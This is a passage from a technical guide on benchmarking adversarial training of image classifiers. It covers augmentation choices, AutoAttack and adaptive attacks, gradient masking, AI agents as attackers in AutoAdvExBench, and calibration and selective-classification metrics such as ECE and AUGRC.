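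IKL-AT's accuracy under AutoAttack barely changed, from 56.2% to 55.9%, but its failure-detection AUROC on attacked images fell from 93.2% to 90.3%. Its confidence therefore became worse at identifying errors, which robust accuracy would not have revealed. IKL-AT also lost 2.4 points of accuracy on clean images.

Tuning may be part of the cause. Sournac and colleagues list one set of coefficients per method for CIFAR-10, so they apparently didn't retune for each pipeline, and settings that work well with Basic may regularise too strongly when Cutout is added. AWP alone can't explain it, because TRADES-AWP did as well with Cutout as with Basic.

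TRADES ranks last in the AugMix column, with a robust accuracy of 47.7% and a standard deviation of 7.8 points. Two runs near 52% and one near 39% would produce those figures, so the ranking probably reflects one failed run more than a general weakness. When the spread is this large, a benchmark should publish the individual runs.

Rankings don't always depend on the pipeline this much. On CIFAR-100 with the same network, IKL-AT has the best AUGRC of the six baselines in all four columns.

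### One pipeline, several, or the best for each method

Using a single fixed pipeline, such as Pan and Yao's basic augmentation (Basic), takes the least compute, but the results support claims only about that pipeline. In Sournac and colleagues' experiments, IKL-AT was one of the best baselines for selective classification on CIFAR-10 with Basic but the worst with Cutout. If the budget allows only one pipeline, Basic is the safest choice because it preserves the labels and overlaps little with the corruption test.

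Training every method with several augmentation pipelines shows whether the ranking depends on the pipeline. In the benchmark by Sournac and colleagues, each pipeline accounts for 84 of the 336 training runs. Rerunning only the leading methods with a new pipeline would save money, but it can miss a change in which method ranks first. A designer who reran only AT-AWP and IKL-AT with Cutout would learn that both had become worse, but not that TRADES-AWP now ranked first.

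The crossed design also tests a new method more severely. EV-AT, which Sournac and colleagues proposed, has the lowest AUGRC in 13 of the 16 combinations of dataset, network and pipeline. In the other three, it loses once to IKL-AT (CIFAR-100, large network, Basic) and twice to plain AT (CIFAR-10, small network, Cutout and AutoAugment), although the Cutout difference is within seed noise. These results support the claim that EV-AT usually, but not always, ranks errors better under the tested conditions. Designers should report results separately for each pipeline, since an average over four pipelines hides reversals and depends on which four they picked.

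Comparing methods with their best pipelines is useful to a user who is free to choose the augmentation. In the table above, the best scores are 7.30 for AT-AWP with Basic, 7.37 for TRADES-AWP with Cutout and 7.38 for IKL-AT with Basic, so these three methods are practically equal with their best pipelines. Under the rules for equal tuning, every method must be able to try the same pipelines, and the selection must use validation images instead of the test scores used in this illustration. The designer must also fix the selection metric beforehand, since the best pipeline can depend on it. TRADES-AWP, for example, has its best AUGRC with Cutout but its best average accuracy with AutoAugment. If corruption accuracy influences the choice, the validation corruptions must differ from the test corruptions, or the winning pipeline may be the one that most resembles the test.

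## Setting the attack budget and checking that the attack works

After training, two more choices affect a network's measured robust accuracy: how far the attacker may change each image, and how well the attack searches within that limit. A weak search can make an otherwise careful comparison unreliable. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack and tested it on 49 published networks without random components. They measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of them. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 percentage points for eight. A later list in their public code, *AutoAttack* (Croce and Hein, 2020), includes a defence whose robust accuracy falls from 71.2% to 1.35%.

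### Choosing the norm and epsilon

Every method in a comparison needs the same norm and the same limit $\epsilon$. The usual values are:

| Dataset | $\ell_\infty$ limit | $\ell_2$ limit |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | – |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 3 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.3 | – |

These values are conventions, but they roughly fit what a benchmark needs. The perturbation has to be small enough that a person would still give the image the same label, and large enough to separate strong networks from weak ones. At 8/255, a conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network gets almost every image wrong, while most adversarially trained ones classify about 40% to 74% correctly.

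An attack limit chosen for one dataset can't simply be reused on another. A change of 0.3, or 76 colour levels, would badly damage a photograph. MNIST digits, however, are almost entirely black and white. Under the same limit, a black pixel can rise only to 0.3 and a white one can fall only to 0.7, so rounding every value to 0 or 1 would restore the original.

ImageNet's $\ell_\infty$ limit is half that of CIFAR-10, but its images usually have 49 times as many values. The largest $\ell_2$ change this limit allows, $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ values, is therefore 6.09, against 1.74 for CIFAR-10. The $\ell_2$ limits, 3 for ImageNet and 0.5 for CIFAR-10, allow similar changes per value. An $\ell_2$ change of 3 spread evenly over an ImageNet image moves each value by 2.0 levels, slightly less than a change of 0.5 does on CIFAR-10.

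Papers don't always follow these conventions. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) uses 8/255 on ImageNet, twice the usual limit. Smaller deviations matter too. Some CIFAR-10 papers, including the one on TRADES, use 0.031 instead of 8/255, which allows each pixel value to change by 7.9 levels instead of 8. The published TRADES network's accuracy drops from 84.9% on clean images to 53.1% under AutoAttack at that limit, or about four points per level. If accuracy falls evenly, the extra 0.1 level would lower it by about 0.4 points, almost a third of the 1.3-point gap between TRADES and AT in the matched comparison by Sournac and colleagues.

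The main test should use the norm that all the methods trained against. Testing with a second norm can show whether the robustness carries over to other perturbations, although real attacks may not match either norm.

### Reporting a curve as well as a point

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, compared defences mainly with robustness curves, which plot accuracy against either the perturbation limit or the amount of computation in the attack. They found that the ranking of defences could change as either quantity varied. The curves in ARES-Bench build on this work.

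The curve starts at $\epsilon = 0$, where its height is the clean accuracy. If one network leads on clean images and another leads at 8/255, their curves must cross somewhere in between. This happens in the FastAT benchmark by Pan and Yao. GAT, one of the fast methods, scores 85.1% on clean images and 49.2% under AutoAttack. PGD-AT-WA, the AT baseline with weight averaging, scores 82.4% and 50.5%. If both declined in a straight line, with $\epsilon$ in colour levels, they would meet where

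$$85.10 - 4.49\,\epsilon = 82.36 - 3.98\,\epsilon,$$

at about 5.4 levels. GAT would then win a benchmark that tested only at 4/255, and PGD-AT-WA wins at 8/255. Real curves bend, so the crossing may lie elsewhere. Curves can also cross because networks trained with different limits, as with the two ResNet-152s in ARES-Bench.

Two kinds of attack can measure the curve of accuracy against the perturbation limit $\epsilon$. A fixed-budget attack, such as PGD, looks for any error within a given limit, so it has to run again at each limit. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error on each image, so one run gives the whole curve. Suppose the smallest perturbations for five images are 0, 3, 6, 9 and 14 levels, where 0 means that the network misclassifies the clean image. Accuracy is then 80% at $\epsilon = 0$, 60% at four levels and 40% at eight.

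The true curve of accuracy against attack budget can never rise, because a larger ball contains every perturbation in a smaller one. If a network scores higher at 6/255 than at 4/255, the attack at 6/255 has missed errors that the attack at 4/255 found. The area under the curve is a poor replacement for the curve itself. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) points out that the area depends on clean accuracy, so it doesn't allow a fair comparison of networks whose clean accuracy differs.

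### Computation is a separate budget

"Attack budget" can mean the perturbation limit or the amount of computation allowed, and a paper should state both. The number of steps alone doesn't measure computation, because some attacks restart several times or search for good settings internally. Cinà and colleagues count each forward or backward pass through the network as a query and give every attack the same number of queries.

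More steps also don't guarantee a better attack. The table below gives robust accuracy for five of the CIFAR-10 methods that Pan and Yao tested.

| Method | PGD-10 | PGD-50 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT-WA | 55.05% | 54.17% | 50.49% |
| LIET | 56.69% | 55.97% | 49.99% |
| GAT | 54.91% | 53.81% | 49.15% |
| PGD-AT | 48.35% | 46.31% | 44.33% |
| SSAT | 52.40% | 51.46% | 38.33% |

GAT's accuracy is 5.8 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-10, while increasing PGD from 10 to 50 steps lowers it by only 1.1 points. The drop differs between methods, so the choice of attack changes the ranking. LIET leads PGD-AT-WA by 1.8 points under PGD-50 but trails it by 0.5 points under AutoAttack, about four times the standard error. SSAT leads PGD-AT by 5.2 points under PGD-50 but trails it by 6.0 under AutoAttack.

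PGD-AT-WA and SSAT each lose about 0.9 points when PGD goes from 10 steps to 50. AutoAttack lowers PGD-AT-WA by another 3.7 points and SSAT by another 13.1. The PGD columns alone don't show this difference. When a score stops falling, the attack may have found nearly all the errors, or it may be stuck. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size often gets stuck, since its loss levels off after a few steps.

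### The four parts of AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order. It was still the standard tool in September 2026, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

| Attack | Information it uses | Computation per image |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APGD-CE | Gradient of the classification loss | 1 run of 100 steps |
| 2. APGD-T | Gradient of a loss aimed at one wrong class | 9 runs of 100 steps |
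| 3. FAB-T | Gradients of the logits | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| 4. Square | Output scores only | Up to 5,000 queries |

Auto-PGD (APGD) is a version of PGD that chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of $2\epsilon$, wide enough to cross the whole ball. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if neither the best loss nor the step size has changed since then. After each halving, it returns to the best point so far. This lets the attack search the ball broadly at first and then refine the most promising point.

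The first attack uses the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, which is also the usual training loss for classifiers. This loss can fail when the network is very confident. For example, if the logits 4, 2 and 1 are multiplied by 100, the predicted label stays the same, but the probability of the second class drops to about $e^{-200}$, which is too small for a 32-bit floating-point number. The computer stores it as zero, the gradient becomes zero, and APGD has no direction to move in.

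For this reason, Croce and Hein introduced a second loss, the difference of logits ratio:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. For the logits 4, 2 and 1, with the first class correct, the loss is $-2/3$. Multiplying the logits by 100 doesn't change the loss, because the factor cancels. The choice of loss matters much more than the step-size rule. With cross-entropy, the average robust accuracy over 43 networks was 54.8% under the most successful fixed-step version of PGD and 54.0% under APGD. Switching APGD to DLR lowered the average to 48.5%.

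APGD-T uses a version of DLR that pushes the image towards one chosen class. It runs once for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which on CIFAR-10 are all the wrong classes. For one defence, the targeted attack lowered robust accuracy from 48.4% to 35.9%, although it also had 900 steps, compared with 500 for the untargeted attack.

FAB-T is a minimum-norm attack. It approximates the boundary between the correct class and a target class by a flat surface, moves the image towards that surface, and repeats. Square uses no gradients. It changes square patches of the image at random and keeps a change if it moves the network's scores closer to a misclassification.

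AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if all four of its attacks fail on it. The combined accuracy can therefore be lower than the accuracy under any single attack. On one network, accuracy was 56.6%, 35.9%, 35.4% and 61.3% under the individual attacks, and 34.2% under all four combined. AutoAttack stops attacking an image once one attack succeeds, which saves computation when measuring accuracy but creates problems for measuring confidence.

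### Gradient masking and its signs

A network masks its gradients when adversarial examples exist inside the ball but the gradients don't lead the attack to them. The network then looks robust to gradient attacks, but other attacks can still fool it. Rounding the input causes this, and very large logits can too. One CIFAR-10 network had 81.3% accuracy on clean images and 79.7% under APGD-CE, but only 41.2% under APGD-T. Even plain PGD worked much better after Croce and Hein divided this network's logits by a constant, which doesn't change any predicted label.

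Randomness in a network can also make gradient attacks less effective, so AutoAttack has a separate version for randomised networks that averages 20 gradients at each step. It reduced one randomised defence's accuracy under attack from a reported 40.8% to 18.2%.

Several signs can reveal masking:

- **A black-box attack beats the gradient attacks.** Square has less information than APGD and should do worse. On the original AT network, it leaves 53.1% and APGD-T leaves 44.3%. The order is reversed for k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the strongest signals in each layer, so that tiny input changes can switch parts of the network on and off. Its paper reported 52.4%. FAB-T found no errors at all and APGD-T left 32.3%, but Square left 20.4%.
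- **More steps don't help, but another loss does.** As SSAT shows, a flat score under PGD is ambiguous on its own. A large further drop under a different attack suggests that PGD was stuck.
- **Accuracy stays high at a huge $\epsilon$.** With a limit of 128/255, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The network then gives all of them one label, so its accuracy on ten equally common classes can't exceed 10%. If PGD leaves more than that, it has failed to find a perturbation that needs no search.
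- **Many gradient values are exactly zero, or absurdly large steps work best.** Croce and Hein found that a fixed step of $2\epsilon$ beat APGD mainly on networks with masked gradients.

None of these signs proves that a defense hides gradients. On MNIST, Square was stronger than the gradient attacks on nearly every network, including the original AT network (88.6% robust accuracy against 90.6%), which has no mechanism designed to hide gradients. Even so, when Square is stronger, the gradient attacks alone overestimate robustness.

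Pan and Yao report only the combined AutoAttack score, so the FastAT results don't show whether SSAT masks its gradients. Separate scores for each of AutoAttack's attacks would show whether the targeted loss or the black-box search caused the drop in accuracy.

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) turns signs like these into six automatic checks of a gradient attack. Four detect missing gradients, predictions that change between identical runs, a loss that is still rising when the attack stops, and failure even without a perturbation limit. The fifth detects attacks that reach an adversarial example but return a later point that the network classifies correctly. The sixth applies to attacks that use a substitute network, and detects examples that fool the substitute but not the target. Unlike a final score, these checks can indicate how to fix the attack,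 for example with more steps or a different loss.

### Checking the attack code

A faulty implementation can also weaken an attack. Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to compare implementations of gradient attacks, and tested 102 of them on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each network, they plotted the lowest accuracy that any attack reached at each $\epsilon$. An attack's optimality measures how close its accuracy curve comes to this one, with 100% for a perfect match. The final score is the average over the networks.

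APGD was among the best attacks overall. On CIFAR-10, its optimality was 90.9% in the AdvLib library but only 26% in ART. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. A paper that says only "we used APGD" therefore leaves out implementation details that could change its results more than the training objective does. Even 100% optimality would mean only that no other attack in the collection did better.

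AttackBench also keeps the best perturbation an attack finds during its run. Many libraries return the last one instead, a fault that one of the 2022 indicators detects.

### How much of AutoAttack to run

In *Less Is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025) switched on AutoAttack's parts one after another, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the robust accuracy implied by their attack success rates for an ordinary robust WideResNet-28-10 and for a network protected by k-winners-take-all. The query counts are for the ordinary network.

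| Attacks run | Ordinary network | k-winners-take-all | Average queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 71.4% | 35.7% | 196 |
| + APGD-T | 67.8% | 24.4% | 1,440 |
| + FAB-T | 67.8% | 24.4% | 3,290 |
| + Square | 67.8% | 13.5% | 6,683 |

On the ordinary network, the last two attacks took 77% of the running time and found no further errors. The result was almost the same on two other ordinary networks. On the masked network, the Square attack lowered the score by another 11 points. Melis and colleagues recommend using only the first two attacks on standard robust models, and the whole ensemble when someone suspects masking.

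At the speeds they measured on one GPU, the full AutoAttack on all 10,000 test images takes 6.8 hours for the WideResNet and 1.5 hours for a PreActResNet-18. The 336 networks in the design by Sournac and colleagues, half of them large and half small, would need roughly 1,400 GPU-hours. Running only the first two attacks would cut this to about 320. But the recommendation works only if the designer knows which methods mask their gradients, and Square is one of the main ways to find out. Running Square on 1,000 images for every method takes little compute and removes the need to guess.

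A credible evaluation could then proceed as follows:

1. **Reproduce a known result.** Run the attack code on a RobustBench network and compare the score with the published one. A difference of several points suggests a fault in the software, the preprocessing or the scale of $\epsilon$.
2. **Use cheap attacks for cheap decisions.** The first two parts of AutoAttack are enough for comparing settings and for drawing curves. Include a few limits below and above the main one, plus 128/255 as a test of the attack.
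3. **Run each of the four attacks separately on 1,000 images per method.** In the normal mode, Square sees only images that survived the other three, so its own score remains hidden. The public code has an option for separate runs, and warns about some networks for which the standard version may not be suitable.
4. **Run the full ensemble for the main table.** Use all test images, and publish the score of every part along with the combined one.
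5. **Attack the leading methods harder.** Add steps and restarts for at least the top two. If their order changes, every method needs the stronger attack. PGD can serve as an additional check, but only in one direction: a PGD score below the AutoAttack score reveals a problem, while a higher one is what anyone would expect.
6. **Look for anything unusual in the network.** If a method changes the output layer, adds a component or processes the input, the evaluation also needs an attack designed for that method.

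### Attacks designed for the defence

A fixed attack can leave the upper bound on robust accuracy far above the true value. Sometimes a proof also gives a lower bound. For one MNIST network, verification guarantees a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and accuracy under AutoAttack is 93.96%, so the true value lies between the two. But Croce and Hein note that provable defences aren't competitive on CIFAR-10 at large perturbation limits, so most benchmarks have only the upper bound.

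An adaptive attack is designed to lower that bound by using knowledge of the particular defence. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does this for defences that add a "dummy" class for every real one, which gives a CIFAR-10 network 20 outputs. Training steers attacked pictures of cats towards "dummy cat", and a final step turns that answer back into "cat". AutoAttack moves the picture away from "cat", but the easiest way is usually towards "dummy cat", where the defence still gives the right answer. DAWA moves the picture away from both classes at once.

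| Training method with dummy classes | AutoAttack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| AT | 58.6% | 29.5% |
| Consistency-AT | 57.2% | 31.3% |
| MART | 50.2% | 39.8% |

The adaptive attack reverses the order of the three methods. The first method's score under AutoAttack should already have looked suspicious because it is slightly above the best RobustBench score without added images (58.1%), which a much larger network achieved.

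Designing such an attack by hand takes time and skill, so researchers have tried to automate the work. One program searches over combinations of attacks, losses and changes to the network that make it easier to attack. Compared with AutoAttack, it found 3.0% to 50.8% additional adversarial examples on 10 defended models.

For plain adversarial training, the remaining error is probably much smaller. Pan and Yao also ran CR Attack, which they developed with colleagues. On CIFAR-100, it reduced PGD-AT's accuracy to 20.8%, against 21.4% under AutoAttack, and for most other methods the two attacks agreed to within about 0.1 points. AutoAttack with the checks above is therefore a reasonable standard for comparing losses on the same ordinary network. Methods such as TRADES-EMFF, which adds a component, and EV-AT, which changes the meaning of the outputs, need closer attention. The designer should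 at least confirm that the attack's loss matches the rule the network uses to choose its final label.

Unequal effort can also distort the comparison here. A team that designs an adaptive attack only for a competitor's method lowers the upper bound on that method's robust accuracy but not the bound for its own method.

### AI agents as attackers

Carlini, Rando and colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. If AI agents could do that analysis, benchmark designers could run an adaptive attack on every method. *AutoAdvExBench* measures how close agents are to being able to do this. It contains 75 implementations of defences: 51 from researchers' own code or other real repositories, and 24 cleanly coded versions written for a self-study course. The agent receives the code and 1,000 images and must produce adversarial versions of the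 images within the perturbation limit. It succeeds if the network's accuracy on them is less than half its accuracy on the original images.

In the final version of their paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that their strongest ensemble of agents broke 87% of the course exercises but only 37% of the real implementations. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real implementations. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke almost as many exercises (75%) but only 13% of the real implementations. Results on course exercises are therefore a poor guide to how well an agent will attack research code.

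An earlier version of the paper records where the agents got stuck. Carlini and colleagues divided the task into four stages, and the best agent at the time, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, progressed as follows on the 51 real implementations:

| Stage | Implementations completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defended network on an image | 31 |
| Obtain gradients through the whole defence | 22 |
| Carry out a useful one-step attack | 13 |
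| Carry out a useful attack with many steps | 11 |

The agents failed most often before any attack had begun, because they could not get the defence to run in a usable form. No agent broke any of the 16 implementations written in an old version of the TensorFlow library. In the later stages, the agents had gradients that didn't lead to adversarial examples, and they never correctly identified a remedy for the gradient masking. A benchmark designer most needs an expert to find that remedy.

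These agents used models from 2025 or earlier, and agents built on current models would probably break more defences. In *Claudini* (2026), for example, AI agents devised attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones, although the targets were language models rather than image classifiers.

The success criterion in *AutoAdvExBench* is also too coarse for comparing training objectives. The original AT network has an accuracy of 87.1% on clean images and 44.0% under AutoAttack, so even AutoAttack wouldn't count as having broken it. An agent that lowered a leading method's robust accuracy from 54% to 51% could change which method ranks first and still be counted as a failure. For comparing objectives, the agent's score should be how far it lowers the best known robust accuracy. Anyone can verify a successful attack by checking that the images stay within the limit and that the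 network misclassifies them. A failed attack is weaker evidence of robustness, because a software problem may have caused the failure.

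## Defining the metrics

Robust accuracy has a single formula once the attack is fixed. Uncertainty metrics involve more choices, so two papers can report different values of "ECE" or "AUGRC" for identical predictions because they used different bins, norms or units. A benchmark therefore has to publish the formula and settings for every metric it reports.

### Expected calibration error

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), sort the $n$ predictions into $B$ bins by confidence, measure the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and weight each gap by the bin's share of the images:

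$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\big|$$

A lower calibration error is better. Bins can have equal width, such as 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1.0, or equal mass, with the same number of images in each. Most papers use 15 bins of equal width. The table shows the results of several binning rules for the invented network from earlier, which classified ten images and made errors at confidences of 0.92, 0.70 and 0.55.

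| Binning rule | ECE |
|---|---|
| 1 bin | 12.8% |
| 5 bins of equal width | 12.8% |
| 5 bins of equal mass | 18.6% |
| 10 bins of equal width | 21.8% |
| 10 bins of equal mass (one image each) | 30.6% |

In a wide bin, overconfidence on some images can cancel underconfidence on others, which hides miscalibration. A narrow bin holds too few images to measure accuracy reliably. With one image per bin, accuracy is either 0 or 1, and even a perfectly calibrated network would get a large ECE.

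The effect is smaller on real test sets but doesn't disappear. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), which studies a model that isn't an image classifier, reports an ECE of 13.3% with five equal-width bins and 15.6% with twenty. Three sets of confidences ranked in the same order under every binning rule, but temperature scaling's lead over another recalibration method was 3.5 points with ten equal-width bins and 1.4 points with ten equal-mass bins.

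Small samples tend to push ECE up, because a chance gap in either direction counts as an error. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated network with the confidences of a real CIFAR-10 ResNet. Its ECE on samples of 200 images was consistently far above zero. A calibrated bin with accuracy $a$ and $m$ images has an expected gap of roughly $0.8\sqrt{a(1-a)/m}$. With 15 equal-mass bins, each with accuracy near 80%, the expected ECE is about 3.9% for 1,000 images and 1.2% for 10,000. The bias is worst for well-calibrated networks, so ECE tends to understate the differences between good methods.

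Roelofs and colleagues found that estimates of expected calibration error (ECE) were less biased with equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of images. Confidences on CIFAR images cluster near 1, so equal-width bins put most images into the top bin and leave the others almost empty. They also propose ECE-sweep, which uses the largest number of equal-mass bins for which accuracy never falls as confidence rises from one bin to the next. They used each metric to choose among three recalibration methods for ten networks. Choosing by ECE-sweep gave the best method for seven networks, and choosing by ordinary ECE did so for three. However, they judged which method was best using fitted curves on which accuracy always rises with confidence. ECE-sweep relies on the same assumption, so the test probably favoured it.

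The number of bins can grow with the sample size $n$, but only more slowly than $n$. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) cites a proposal to make the number of bins proportional to $n^{1/3}$, which gives about 22 bins for 10,000 images if the constant is one.

*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) estimates calibration error without bins. It trains a recalibration function on part of the data and measures how much that function improves a suitable loss on the rest. An imperfect function recovers only part of the calibration error, so V-ECE is too low on average. A designer who reports it next to binned ECE has two estimates that usually err in opposite directions. The true error doesn't always lie between them, because wide bins can also make binned ECE too low.

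A simpler check for miscalibration uses only the network's confidences to simulate outcomes. The evaluator marks each prediction as correct at random, with a probability equal to its confidence, and computes the expected calibration error (ECE) on these simulated outcomes. Repeating this a thousand times gives the range of ECE values expected from a perfectly calibrated network with the same confidences. If the real ECE falls within that range, the test set provides no evidence of miscalibration.

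"ECE" also refers to different formulas. *h-calibration* (2025) uses four versions: equal width, equal mass, a squared version, and a debiased one that corrects for sampling noise. Squaring the gaps before averaging and taking the root afterwards raises the ten-image network's ECE from 12.8% to 19.1% with five equal-width bins. The "calibration error" of Hesse and colleagues is the geometric mean of ECE and a related metric with adaptive bins. Comparing such numbers across papers requires recomputing them from the stored predictions.

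### Temperature scaling

With the constant $T > 0$, temperature scaling changes the softmax formula to

$$p_c^{(T)} = \frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

With $T = 2$, the logits 4, 2 and 1 give the top class a probability of 0.63 instead of 0.84. The predicted label never changes. $T$ is chosen to minimise the log loss (defined below) on images that the network didn't train on.

Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) argue in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* that log-likelihoods can only be compared fairly when each model is at its best temperature. In one of their ImageNet experiments, they averaged an ensemble's predictions over randomly altered copies of each test image. This worsened the log-likelihood at $T = 1$ but improved it when each system had its own temperature. The averaging had improved the probabilities, but a poorly chosen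 temperature hid the improvement.

A benchmark should still report the scores before temperature scaling, because some users will deploy the network without it. The difference between the scores before and after scaling is the improvement that comes from fitting a single temperature. A training objective that improves calibration only at $T = 1$ offers little to anyone willing to fit a temperature, which takes a few seconds.

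The validation images set aside for tuning can also be used to fit the temperature $T$. For published CIFAR networks trained on all the training images, Ashukha and colleagues split the test set in two, fit $T$ on each half and score the other half. They average the results over five random splits. Fitting and scoring on the same images would make each method look slightly better than it is.

### Log-likelihood and the Brier score

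A proper scoring rule is a loss whose expected value is lowest when the stated probabilities are the true ones. The two usual choices are the negative log-likelihood, or log loss, and the Brier score:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log p_{i,y_i}, \qquad \mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i\sum_c \big(p_{i,c} - \mathbb{1}[y_i=c]\big)^2$$

For the earlier example with probabilities 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, the log loss is 0.17 and the Brier score is 0.04 if the first class is correct. If the third class is correct, they are 3.17 and 1.64. Log loss has no upper limit, so a few very confident errors can dominate it, whereas one image can add at most 2 to the Brier sum. Ashukha and colleagues divide the Brier score by the number of classes, but Berta and colleagues don't, so their scores for the same CIFAR-10 predictions would differ by a factor of ten.

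The expected value of a proper loss is the sum of calibration error and refinement error. According to *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025), refinement error is the loss left after the best possible recalibration. Two hypothetical networks, each classifying 80 of 100 images correctly, illustrate why both parts matter. For simplicity, the Brier score here is computed only on whether each prediction is correct.

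| | Network P | Network Q |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the 80 correct predictions | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Confidence on the 20 errors | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| ECE (one bin per confidence value) | 0% | 36% |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.144 |
| Part due to calibration | 0 | 0.144 |
| Remainder | 0.160 | 0 |
| Error rate at 80% coverage | 20% on average | 0% |

Like the earlier network that gave every prediction a confidence of 0.70, P is perfectly calibrated but useless for abstention. Q is badly calibrated, but rejecting its predictions with confidence below 0.65 removes every error, and it has the lower Brier score. Mapping 0.70 to 1 and 0.60 to 0 would reduce Q's loss to zero. Temperature scaling can't do this because it moves every top probability in the same direction.

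Anyone can turn an ordinary network into something like P by replacing all its confidences with its validation accuracy. Accuracy stays the same and ECE falls almost to zero. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, warn that trivial recalibration methods can look state of the art in papers that report only calibration and accuracy. They ask that papers also report a metric such as log loss.

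Accuracy largely determines proper scores, which is a drawback in this kind of benchmark. In experiments by Ashukha and colleagues, log-likelihood at the best temperature had a correlation above 0.95 with accuracy. A method may lead on log loss only because it makes fewer errors, so a claim that its uncertainty estimates are better needs a metric that separates their quality from accuracy.

### Risk-coverage curves and their summaries

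A risk-coverage curve shows how selective risk changes as the confidence threshold falls and coverage grows. The horizontal axis should show coverage rather than the threshold. Two networks with different temperatures accept different numbers of images at the same threshold, which makes curves plotted against the threshold hard to compare.

The curve can also show generalised risk, which is the number of errors among accepted images divided by the total number of images. It equals selective risk times coverage. If a network accepts 50 of 100 images and misclassifies five of those 50, its selective risk is 10% and its generalised risk is 5%.

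Three summaries cover all thresholds at once:

- **Failure-detection AUROC** is the share of correctly ordered pairs of one error and one correct prediction, with ties counted as half. The ten-image network has $3 \times 7 = 21$ pairs and ranks 16 of them correctly, so its AUROC is 76%.
- **AURC** is the area under the curve of selective risk.
- **AUGRC** is the area under the curve of generalised risk.

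AURC and AUGRC both weight each error by its position in the confidence ranking. Let $G$ be the share of images with lower confidence than the misclassified image. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* that an error's weight in AURC is $-\ln(1-G)$. In AUGRC, the weight is $G$.

| Position of the error | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC |
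|---|---|---|
| Median confidence | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Top 1% | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| Top 0.01% (the most confident image in 10,000) | 9.2 | 1.00 |

The weights average 1 in AURC and 0.5 in AUGRC. A random ranking therefore gives an AURC equal to the overall error rate and an AUGRC of half that rate.

Papers also report the same metric on different scales. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) introduced AUGRC and multiplies it by 1,000, while Sournac and colleagues multiply it by 100. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network scores 4.93 in the first paper, and the AT network scores 2.79 on clean images in the second. If both are multiplied by 100, the ordinary network is far better, at 0.49 against 2.79.

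### Splitting AUGRC into accuracy and ranking

AUGRC has a simple formula in terms of accuracy $a$ and AUROC. Draw two images at random and use the confidence of the second as the threshold. AUGRC is the probability that the first image is an error and passes that threshold. This can happen in two ways:

1. Both images are errors, with probability $(1-a)^2$. The first is the more confident of the two half of the time.
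2. The first is an error and the second is correct, with probability $a(1-a)$. The error is the more confident one with probability $1-\mathrm{AUROC}$.

Adding the two cases gives

$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = (1-\mathrm{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2.$$

The last term is what remains under a perfect ranking, and the first is what an imperfect ranking adds. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the AT network of Sournac and colleagues with the Basic pipeline has an accuracy of 0.8511 and an AUROC of 0.8678. The formula gives 0.0168 + 0.0111 = 0.0278 (each number is rounded separately), and the published value is 2.79 on their scale. A small difference is normal because the formula is exact for each run but not for averages over three seeds.

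The formula can also be used to calculate AUROC from accuracy and AUGRC, which is useful when a paper reports AUROC only in an appendix. The table shows this calculation for four methods on clean images, with AUGRC multiplied by 100.

| Method | Accuracy | AUGRC | Part left by a perfect ranking | Part due to ranking | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 85.1% | 2.79 | 1.11 | 1.68 | 86.7% |
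| TRADES | 84.5% | 3.83 | 1.20 | 2.63 | 79.9% |
| IKL-AT | 85.0% | 3.48 | 1.12 | 2.36 | 81.4% |
| EV-AT | 88.2% | 2.20 | 0.70 | 1.50 | 85.6% |

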